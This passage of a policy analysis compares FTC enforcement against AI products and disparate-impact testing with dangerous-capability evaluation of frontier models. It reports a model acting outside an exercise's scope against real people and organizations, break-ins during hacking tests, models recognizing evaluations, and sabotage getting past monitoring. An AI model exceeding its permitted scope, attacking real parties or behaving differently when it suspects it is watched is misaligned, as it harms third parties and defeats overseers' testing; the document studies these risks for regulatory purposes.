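Investigators also had to show racial bias without a record of each shopper's race, so they compared neighborhoods. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly White ones. According to a passage of the complaint that EFF quotes, White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores, but about 60 percent of the stores with the cameras were in areas where they were not. Alert logs, vendor contracts and training materials were enough for this evidence, so FTC staff did not need to run the software themselves.

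The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. Before using any automated biometric system again, the company must have proof that the system is accurate. It must then train its staff, keep testing, notify the people it adds to a watchlist, and shut the system down if errors put customers at risk. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* notes that the company must also monitor for harms that fall disproportionately on people of a particular race, sex, age or disability.

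The order's terms for face recognition are close to what many safety advocates want from frontier AI developers: test before use, keep monitoring, and stop if the risk can't be controlled. But the order came three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology and eleven years after it had started. Because the company agreed to the terms, no judge had to decide whether they were specific enough to avoid the objection that led a court to vacate the LabMD order.

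Since 2010, an FTC order had also required Rite Aid to run a data-security program. The FTC alleged that the company had vetted some "high risk" vendors through conversation alone. The order allowed the FTC to bring a second charge, but it did not prevent the alleged carelessness. The agency's announcement, made when Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, mentions no payment for either charge.

### False claims about AI products

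The FTC's other AI cases mostly allege deception. The companies neither admitted nor contested most of the allegations, so the evidence column lists what the FTC relied on rather than what a court found.

| Case | Conduct | Theory | Timing | Remedy and money | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | False face matches in stores | Unfair | Conduct 2012–2020, settlement December 2023 | Five-year ban, deletion, testing duties; no payment announced | Alert logs, contracts, training materials |
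| Evolv | Overstated the accuracy of weapons scanners | Deceptive | School contracts from April 2022, settlement November 2024 | Some schools could cancel; no payment announced | Missed weapons, company's advice to schools |
| IntelliVision | Claimed unbiased face recognition | Deceptive | Claims from 2018, final order January 2025 | 20-year order with testing duties; no payment announced | Federal test results |
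| DoNotPay | Sold an untested "AI lawyer" | Deceptive | Subscriptions from 2021, final order January 2025 | $193,000 and notices to subscribers | Company had run no tests |
| Rytr | Offered a tool that could write fake reviews | Unfair, and supplying the means to deceive | Order December 2024, withdrawn December 2025 | Ban on the review service, later lifted | Sample reviews, usage records |
| Workado | Overstated the accuracy of an AI-text detector | Deceptive | Complaint April 2025, final order the same year | Evidence and record-keeping duties | Independent test |
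| Air AI | Made false earnings claims | Deceptive | Complaint August 2025, proposed settlement March 2026 | $18 million judgment, $50,000 payable | Sales and refund promises |
| Cox Media Group | Sold an AI product that did not exist | Deceptive | On sale by late 2023, final order August 2026 | $930,000 with two partner firms; 20-year orders | What customers received |

Among the products in the FTC's AI cases, the scanners Evolv sold to schools come closest to a safety product. The company advertised that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The school raised the sensitivity, and half the alarms became false, according to the FTC. A developer faces the same trade-off when it makes its model refuse more requests to prevent misuse. The FTC could pursue the developer for advertising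 that the safeguard doesn't block harmless requests, without having to decide how strict the safeguard should be.

The commissioners agreed on the Evolv complaint but disagreed about part of the remedy. Holyoak (2024) supported the case but objected to letting schools cancel multi-year contracts.

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software for home security systems, claiming it had "zero gender or racial bias" and was among the most accurate on the market. The FTC checked the accuracy claim against public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, to which IntelliVision had submitted its algorithm. The algorithm did not rank in the top 100, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The company had also claimed to train the software on millions of faces, but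 it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

The FTC can check a technical claim by comparing the advertisement with another agency's test results, which is a promising approach for a consumer agency. The US center that evaluates frontier models began inside NIST, so the FTC could easily use the same approach for those models if the center resumed publishing its research. The FTC could still demand a developer's own test records, but a company that tested badly or not at all would have few useful ones.

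Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, according to the FTC. Guessing would score 50 percent on a sample split evenly between human and AI writing. The company claimed to have trained the model on blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well as other text, but it had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025).

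The FTC (2025) ordered Workado to keep the test protocols and underlying data for any evidence it relies on. A similar clause would be valuable in an order against a frontier developer, because a published safety score shows little about how hard the testers tried. But the order defines good evidence partly by what the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. Experts know how to check whether an AI-text detector labeled a paragraph correctly. They agree much less about what a model's failure to help design a pathogen proves, since better prompting or further training might bring out the skill.

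The 2026 cases moved further from technical questions. Cox Media Group and two marketing firms told small businesses that their "Active Listening" AI could find customers from conversations near phones and smart speakers. The companies had no such technology and delivered email lists bought from data brokers (Rijo, 2026, *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*). The orders bar them from misrepresenting their services and their use of voice data for 20 years, and each later breach carries a civil penalty. Bankruptcy would not cancel the debt. Air AI, which sold AI business services with false promises of earnings, will pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because it cannot afford more, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026).

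The FTC can move faster when consumers are losing money. In its case against Ecommerce Empire Builders, which sold courses and ready-made online shops with promises of AI-driven profit, a federal court temporarily halted the scheme and put a receiver in charge before any final ruling, according to the FTC. Customers had already paid by then, and no case in the table involved a court order that stopped an AI developer before anyone was hurt.

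### The Rytr order and its reversal

The Rytr case came nearest to holding an AI developer responsible for other people's misuse. The company's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The 2024 settlement banned the company from offering a service for generating reviews. The order lasted a year and six days, until the FTC reversed it on December 22, 2025 (Krawiec, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*).

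The White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC in July 2025 to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and his fellow commissioner Mark Meador went further and concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation. They said the previous majority had not alleged that Rytr knew its users were using its reviews to break the law, or that anyone had published a fake one. In their view, the majority had therefore not shown that injury was likely, and it had dismissed the tool's legitimate uses without evidence.

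Much of this criticism is fair. The complaint would have been far stronger if the FTC had found fake reviews on a shopping site and traced them to Rytr. The commissioners also accepted that a supplier could be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people.

This reasoning sets a high standard of proof for frontier risks, though. If the FTC treated a log full of requests for ransomware as it now treats Rytr's records, it would also want evidence that the developer had reason to know what the users intended, and that the code had caused injury or was likely to. A developer that discovered a new danger in testing, before any criminal had used it, would have a good defense.

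The reversal also shows that a settlement gives a legal theory little protection. No court ruled on the theory against Rytr, so a new pair of commissioners could reject it without overcoming any precedent. Rite Aid's order is somewhat safer because the FTC filed it in federal court, where changing it takes a judge's approval, but the theory behind it is just as untested.

The FTC has shown no interest in replacing case-by-case settlements with a rule. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer-protection bureau, said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

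### Overcharging at car dealerships

The best evidence that the FTC can prove discrimination comes from cases that did not involve AI. Car dealers that arrange loans can often add a markup to the lender's interest rate. In 2020 the FTC accused Bronx Honda, a New York dealership, of telling salespeople to charge Black and Hispanic customers higher markups, and the dealership paid $1.5 million to settle. In 2022 the Napleton group of dealerships paid $10 million in a case the FTC brought jointly with Illinois. The complaint alleged that Black customers paid about $190 more in interest and $99 more for extras than similar White customers.

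Passport, a group of dealerships near Washington, agreed to pay about $3.4 million later that year. The FTC charged racial discrimination as an unfair practice in its own right, alongside a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Selbst and Barocas wanted the agency to bring such unfairness charges more widely, but Passport settled before a court could rule on whether the law allowed them.

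These cases depend on comparing many similar transactions. Car lenders are generally not allowed to record a borrower's race, so investigators usually have to estimate it from names and addresses, then check whether income, credit history or loan size explains any gap between racial groups. The same staff could examine an AI lending model in much the same way, but they could not use this method to assess the chance that a model will escape its developer's control.

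### Orders to delete models

The FTC had required model deletion before its Rite Aid order. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested Facebook profiles through a personality quiz, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The firm had collapsed and did not contest the case.

Everalbum, a photo-storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it offered to other businesses. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the models as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

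In 2023 the FTC obtained similar terms from Edmodo, an education platform, and from Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, whose workers had watched customers' private videos. Ring also paid $5.8 million. Amazon paid $25 million over children's Alexa recordings. Its order restricted how it could use certain recordings to improve its products but did not require it to destroy the Alexa models. The FTC does not always require deletion, even when it alleges concealment. In March 2026 OkCupid, a dating app, settled charges that it had given an unrelated company access to millions of users' data and tried to hide it. The terms that Retail Consumer Products Law lists only prohibit future misrepresentations.

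These orders are based on the principle that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. That principle fits a small face-recognition model trained on a known set of photos. A frontier model learns from a large part of the public internet, so a few thousand improperly collected chats might make up a tiny fraction of its training data. Read literally, an order covering any model developed with those chats would apply to the whole product. A developer facing the loss of its product would have strong reason to go to court, and might persuade a judge that the remedy was out of proportion to the violation.

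Deletion orders fit less well when the danger lies in what the model can do, since a model can be dangerous even if its developer obtained every document lawfully. In that case the FTC would want the other part of the Rite Aid order, the duty to stop using a system whose risks the company cannot control. Immediate deletion would also destroy the best evidence, while shutting down access leaves a copy for investigators, who may need to run the model again to learn how an incident happened.

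Deletion also works only on copies that someone can find. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are kept in files that anyone with access can copy. A developer that keeps its weights private may have copies on its own servers, in backups and with cloud partners. The FTC could make the developer delete its own copies and direct its partners to delete theirs, as Rite Aid had to do with its vendors. The agency could ask for sworn confirmation, but it could not be sure that nobody had stolen a copy.

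If the developer has published the weights, the order would come too late to remove every copy. FTC orders typically bind a company, its employees, and people who act together with it and know about the order, so they generally wouldn't cover someone who had independently downloaded the files. The FTC could still make the developer stop distributing the model and ask hosting sites to take it down. That would deter casual users, but a determined attacker would already have a copy, perhaps one retrained to remove its safeguards. Other companies may also have trained their own models on its output, and working out which of those models the order covered would take substantial research.

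### Inquiries into model developers

The FTC has also asked frontier developers for information without taking them to court. It had made three such inquiries before the investigation that news outlets reported in September 2026.

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC asked whether the company's handling of personal data, or its models' false statements about real people, had broken consumer-protection law. It also asked where the training data came from, what had gone wrong in a March 2023 incident that exposed some users' information, and how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a new model. That last question is close to what a frontier regulator would ask. The FTC has never published the answers, and there is no public record of a complaint or settlement resulting from the demand.

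In January 2024, the FTC opened a competition inquiry into the large investments that cloud companies had made in AI developers. Using its study power under Section 6(b), it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide the agreements, the business reasons for them, and details of any say the investors had over product releases. A staff report in January 2025 found that the investors had gained financial rights and varying degrees of influence, that developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services, and that the deals might make it harder for developers to switch partners. The report did not assess whether any of the models were safe, but it showed that the agency could obtain and analyze confidential contracts from all the main parties within a year.

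In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. By then, parents had sued some of these companies over the deaths of teenagers. The agency asked how the companies make money from users' attention, how they design and approve characters, what they tell parents, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. Reviewing the answers could give FTC staff practice in judging whether a test was thorough, which none of the enforcement cases required.

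The FTC had published no findings from its chatbot study by early 2026. It began its earlier study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would come out in mid-2029.

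## Whether disparate-impact tests work on frontier models

The FTC based its claim of racial bias against Rite Aid on a comparison of neighborhoods, and its claims against car dealers on a comparison of loans. Investigators can make such comparisons without understanding how a model works inside. The disparate-impact test from civil rights law is the most developed form of this kind of comparison. It depends on many similar decisions and, ideally, a record of how they turned out, but an evaluator of a frontier model usually has neither.

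### The legal test

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants to interview. In a US employment case, the plaintiff begins by showing a disparity, for example that the software selects women at a substantially lower rate than men. The employer must then show that the software is related to the job and serves a business necessity. Evidence that high scorers later did better work would help. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that meets the same need with a smaller gap.

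European law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that a practice with disproportionate effects is lawful only if it has an "objective and reasonable" justification. The firm must have a legitimate aim and use means proportionate to it. Because the outcome depends on all the circumstances, a firm often cannot tell in advance whether its justification will succeed.

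### When a gap counts

Suppose the software selects 48 percent of men and 36 percent of women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule of thumb in the EEOC's guidelines. The employer might reply that the gap is luck. Analysts usually check this with a z-score, which is the gap divided by the amount of random variation they would expect:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

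Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, which is 42 percent if the groups are the same size.

With 100 men and 100 women, z is about 1.7, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the gap is not statistically significant. Software that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100. With 1,000 in each group and the same software and ratio, z is about 5.4, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10 million tries. The result becomes significant at about 130 applicants per group.

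A gap can also be statistically significant but trivial. If a bank approves 50 percent of 100,000 men and 49 percent of 100,000 women, z is about 4.5, but the ratio is 0.98. The ratio can mislead too. An employer that accepts 96 percent of one group and 90 percent of another has a ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, yet it rejects people in the second group two and a half times as often. As Chien and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers have given the four-fifths rule far more weight than the law does.

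Sometimes the important difference between groups is in the mistakes a system makes about them. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will commit another crime. Its predictions of reoffending were right 61 percent of the time. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been labeled high risk.

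In practice, lenders use several measures. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors to describe how US financial firms test for discrimination. Firms look for gaps that are both statistically and practically significant, but regulators have never told them exactly which test to run. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treats the model as low risk if it does not widen the historical gap. This standard is debatable because past lending conditions may have contributed to the defaults. Lenders can apply it only because they have kept repayment records for decades.

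### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a simple search. The analyst removes one input, retrains the model, measures accuracy and the gap again, then puts the input back and tries another. A hypothetical search on the hiring software might produce these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
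| Original | 80.0% | 48% | 36% | 0.75 |
| Without commuting distance | 79.9% | 48% | 37% | 0.77 |
| Without gaps in employment | 79.7% | 47% | 39% | 0.83 |
| Retrained with different settings | 79.1% | 45% | 41% | 0.91 |

An employer that will not give up any accuracy keeps the original. One that accepts a half-point loss can drop employment gaps, and one that accepts a full point can use the retrained version. The answer therefore depends on how much accuracy loss someone decides is acceptable.

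In lending, executives usually make that choice, and many tolerate almost no loss of performance. One vendor described modelers who would turn down an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common measure because the original scored 0.5. The vendor thought this inconsistent, since firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent as it ages before they retrain it. Some firms build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

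The analyst needs the model's inputs and training code, or at least someone who can retrain it on request. The analyst also needs outcomes, which are incomplete because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it made the loan. Finally, the analyst needs to know each applicant's group membership. Lenders, like the investigators in the car-loan cases, often estimate race from names and addresses using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The method then gives odds of 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or 2 to 1, that the applicant is Black, which is a two-thirds chance. The estimate may be wrong for any one person, but it is useful across thousands.

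Many firms also keep race data away from model developers because they fear that using it to build a model would count as intentional discrimination. Some engineers couldn't see the test results, and compliance staff told them to change the model without saying what was wrong with it. One institution lets modelers check for bias with an automatic tool but limits the number of runs, so that nobody can work out the race data by trying 150 variations.

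An employer that screens résumés with a frontier model can face the same legal test, and the selection rates are as easy to calculate. Finding a less discriminatory alternative is harder because a language model has no short list of inputs to remove, and the employer usually cannot retrain it. The employer can change the instructions, strip out names and addresses, or switch to another model, then compare the rates again. An analyst can also submit the same résumé twice with only the name changed to see whether the result differs. Disparate-impact tests therefore work on a frontier model when the harm is discrimination in a particular use, but a good result for résumés is weak evidence about loans.

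### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Disparate-impact analysts study a model's ordinary behavior, while people testing for dangerous capabilities want its best performance, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92 percent of the time. To get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation, testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools, write better instructions and let it try many times. The supporting software built around a model, known as scaffolding, also matters. The trade association techUK called it a key factor in recent progress in its summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The report drew on research into more than 30 models, including their cyber, chemistry and biology skills.

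In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as attackers would be, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

A model may have a skill even if it fails a test for it, and testers may run out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of a model that passes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, plus a few tests of its own over 10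 business days. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

The next step is to measure how much the model adds to what a person could do anyway. Evaluators call this uplift. Suppose 20 volunteers without biology training use only the internet, while another 20 also use the model. Their task is a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Two of the volunteers without the model succeed, as do seven of those with it. The formula from the hiring example gives a z of about 1.9, just short of significance. With 40 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, z would be about 2.7. (The formula is rough for groups this small, but it shows why small trials often settle nothing.)

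This part of the evaluation resembles civil rights work but is easier in one respect. Evaluators can assign volunteers at random and so attribute a gap to the model, whereas a civil rights analyst has to work with whoever applied. These trials have already influenced developers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's strong biological safeguards partly to "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

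Finally, someone has to decide how much help is too much. In the United States, developers mostly decide this for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them, though updating may be sensible because a threshold written for last year's models can become meaningless. Experts can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside tests do not always check whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, METR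 (2026) did not design its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to check compliance with any particular one.

Realistic tests can also hurt people. During AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tighter controls make a test safer but may make it less like a real attack. A civil rights analyst doesn't face this trade-off, because rerunning a hiring model on last year's applications harms nobody.

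### Failures too rare to find

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a model will do something disastrous, and the model has done nothing disastrous in n independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p, that rate is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
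|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To rule out failure rates above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. At $20 of computing per trial, the tests would cost $6 million. A model that failed once in 100,000 uses could still fail 10,000 times in a billion uses. If one of the 300,000 trials failed, evaluators could rule out only rates above about 1 in 63,000. They would then need about 474,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000.

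Even this is optimistic, because the trials have to resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for unusual requests that work. Running the same prompt 300,000 times provides little evidence about how the model will respond to a different one.

Developers can estimate the risk of a disaster with fewer trials by breaking it into steps. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 1 in 100 situations, gets past the monitoring in 1 in 100 of its attempts, and causes serious damage in 1 in 10 of those cases. Multiplying these gives a total risk of 1 in 100,000, and a few hundred trials could be enough to estimate each rate. But the multiplication is valid only if each rate is measured in cases where the earlier steps have happened. If a model attempts sabotage mainly when it has noticed that nobody is watching, testing the monitoring on ordinary attempts will make the total risk look too low.

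Common failures are much easier to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11 to 35 percent, but that estimate is precise enough to show a problem.

For rarer failures, even choosing a denominator is difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought its models might have had internet access, and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth break-in turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four break-ins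 and nothing else as serious, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But all four happened in hacking exercises that someone had connected to the internet by mistake, and the first pass of the wider search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts. Neither rate predicts what a model would do for a customer who gave it internet access on purpose.

### Models that recognize a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen misled regulators by installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A frontier model can detect a test without anyone programming it to.

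AISI tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

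If evaluators counted only the 4 percent of runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test, they would need about 7.5 million runs to get 300,000 useful ones. Even in those runs, the model might have recognized the test without writing that down.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of such suspicions by having an investigator examine the model's internal states and a judge model score each transcript. In its audits, recognizing a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for the older Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company barely estimates how much this recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.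 Results look too good if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but they might look too bad if it attacks because it thinks the targets are imaginary.

Housing investigators test for discrimination by sending two testers with similar finances but different races to the same landlord and comparing how the landlord treats them. An evaluator could similarly run one scenario with and without signs that it is a test, and compare how often the model misbehaves. This is difficult because the model must not recognize the version without those signs as a test.

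In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results in other developers' models, though Mythos 5 was worse. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly decides real people are imaginary is dangerous to them.

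### A developer's case and its reviewers

For frontier models, the closest thing to an employer's business-necessity defense is a document in which a developer argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* uses numbered claims to make this argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining risk. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

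In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is weak support for the company's case, because limited capabilities become a weaker reason to believe the models are safe as the models improve.

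The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR got much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was honest about these limits and published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but nobody else can check its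 reasoning. In a discrimination lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert can often examine a company's confidential data under a protective order, and a judge settles disputes about what stays secret. An agency with subpoena-like powers could get the same kind of access to a frontier developer.

### What a safety regulator could borrow

The search for a less discriminatory alternative is probably the most useful part of disparate-impact testing to borrow, because a regulator can compare two designs without knowing the absolute probability of a disaster. Suppose a developer tries 200 harmful requests on a model, and a new filter cuts the number that get useful help from 40 to 4 while lowering the share of legitimate tasks the model completes from 90 to 89 percent. The z-score for the drop in harmful help is about 5.8, which is stronger evidence of a difference than in the larger hiring example. The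 regulator can then ask the developer why it released the model without the filter.

This comparison has the same weakness as the hiring one, since someone must decide how much lost usefulness is acceptable. It also uses test requests as a proxy for real misuse. A filter that stops 90 percent of test requests may stop a much smaller share of the people determined enough to cause a disaster, because they will keep rephrasing.

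A regulator could also borrow the burden of justification, but it would need a different trigger. In a discrimination case, the firm has to justify its practice only after someone shows a disparity between groups. For a frontier model, waiting for equivalent evidence could mean waiting for the harm. The duty could instead begin when a model passes a capability test or when a developer plans to release it. Lenders already do something similar internally when they sort models by risk and reserve a full disparate-impact review for those that set prices or decide who gets credit.

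Lenders also document their searches for fairer models because regulators expect it. Frontier developers could similarly record each safeguard they tried, how much it reduced the model's usefulness and, if they rejected it, why. That record would be the best evidence available to an FTC lawyer arguing that a developer skipped a worthwhile precaution.

There is a fair case for training some of the same people to do both kinds of testing. Both need someone who can tell a real gap from noise and notice when a company has picked the measure that suits it. Black and colleagues' account of modelers who found any loss of accuracy unacceptable would help prepare testers for a developer's argument that a safeguard is too burdensome. However, the two kinds of testing require different subject knowledge. A fair-lending analyst can design a sound uplift trial but needs a biologist to judge whether the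 task resembles a step toward a weapon.

Disparate-impact tests compare average outcomes between groups, and averages are a poor measure of harm from frontier models. The harm from a biased hiring tool grows roughly in line with the gap in selection rates and the number of applicants, so an average describes it well. Harm from a frontier model may come almost entirely from one use in a hundred million, which an average would hide.

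Civil rights law also provides a less definite threshold than the four-fifths rule suggests. Several lending staff Black and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to set a number for how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model. A frontier regulator that copied fair lending would face the same arguments about tolerance.

Historical outcomes are the hardest part of disparate-impact testing to replace. A bank can check its predictions against decades of loans, while frontier developers have only a few years of incidents and near misses, mostly in their own files. A shared incident record would help, but it would leave out any incident that the searches behind it missed, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in.

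## Civil rights lawsuits and lending inspections

Developers hold most records of frontier AI incidents, just as companies hold the records that would show whether a hiring or lending model is biased. Under US law, outsiders can get employment records only after someone complains, while lending regulators can also inspect records without a complaint. Both fields have long prohibited disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, so comparing them is one way to judge what inspection adds.

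Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination files a complaint with the EEOC. The agency investigates, then either sues or notifies the applicant that they may sue. Black and colleagues describe the EEOC as almost completely reactive. Lending law, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, also lets victims sue, and regulators such as the CFPB can send examiners on routine visits to a lender's offices, tell the lender to fix what they find, and begin formal enforcement if it doesn't.

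### Lawsuits after the fact

| Company | Who brought the case | Alleged discrimination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup | EEOC, May 2022 | Intentional, by age | $365,000 settlement, August 2023 |
| SafeRent | Rental applicants, May 2022 | Disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants and voucher holders | $2.275 million settlement, November 2024 |
| Meta | Justice Department, June 2022 | Intentional and disparate impact, in housing ads | Immediate settlement, $115,054 penalty, new ad system |
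| Workday | Job applicants, February 2023 | Disparate impact by race, age and disability, later also sex | Pending, hearing in March 2027 |
| Earnest | Massachusetts attorney general, 2025 | Disparate impact in student lending | $2.5 million settlement, July 2025 |

The EEOC caught iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, because one woman reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details and got an interview. By the agency's count, the software had turned away more than 200 qualified people in the United States. Reapplying this way can expose a fixed age limit, but not a model that estimates age from graduation dates and old job titles, because changing the birth date would not change the estimate.

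The Justice Department's case against Meta led to a small penalty but a useful remedy. The department alleged that Facebook's system delivered housing ads in ways that discriminated by race, sex and other traits. The penalty was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, as Chien and colleagues note, but Meta took in that much revenue about every half minute that year. The company also had to build a fairer delivery system and stop using protected traits to target housing ads.

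In January 2023 the two sides set numerical targets for the second duty. By the end of that year, for 91.7 percent of housing ads, the sex breakdown of the people who saw the ad could differ by no more than 10 percent from that of the people eligible to see it. The same limit applied to estimated race for 81 percent of ads. An outside reviewer checked the results. A judge can enforce targets like these much more easily than the vague security order that a court struck down in LabMD's case. An order against a frontier developer could similarly require a safeguard to stop a fixed share of harmful requests in an agreed test, although attackers would not limit themselves to the requests in the test.

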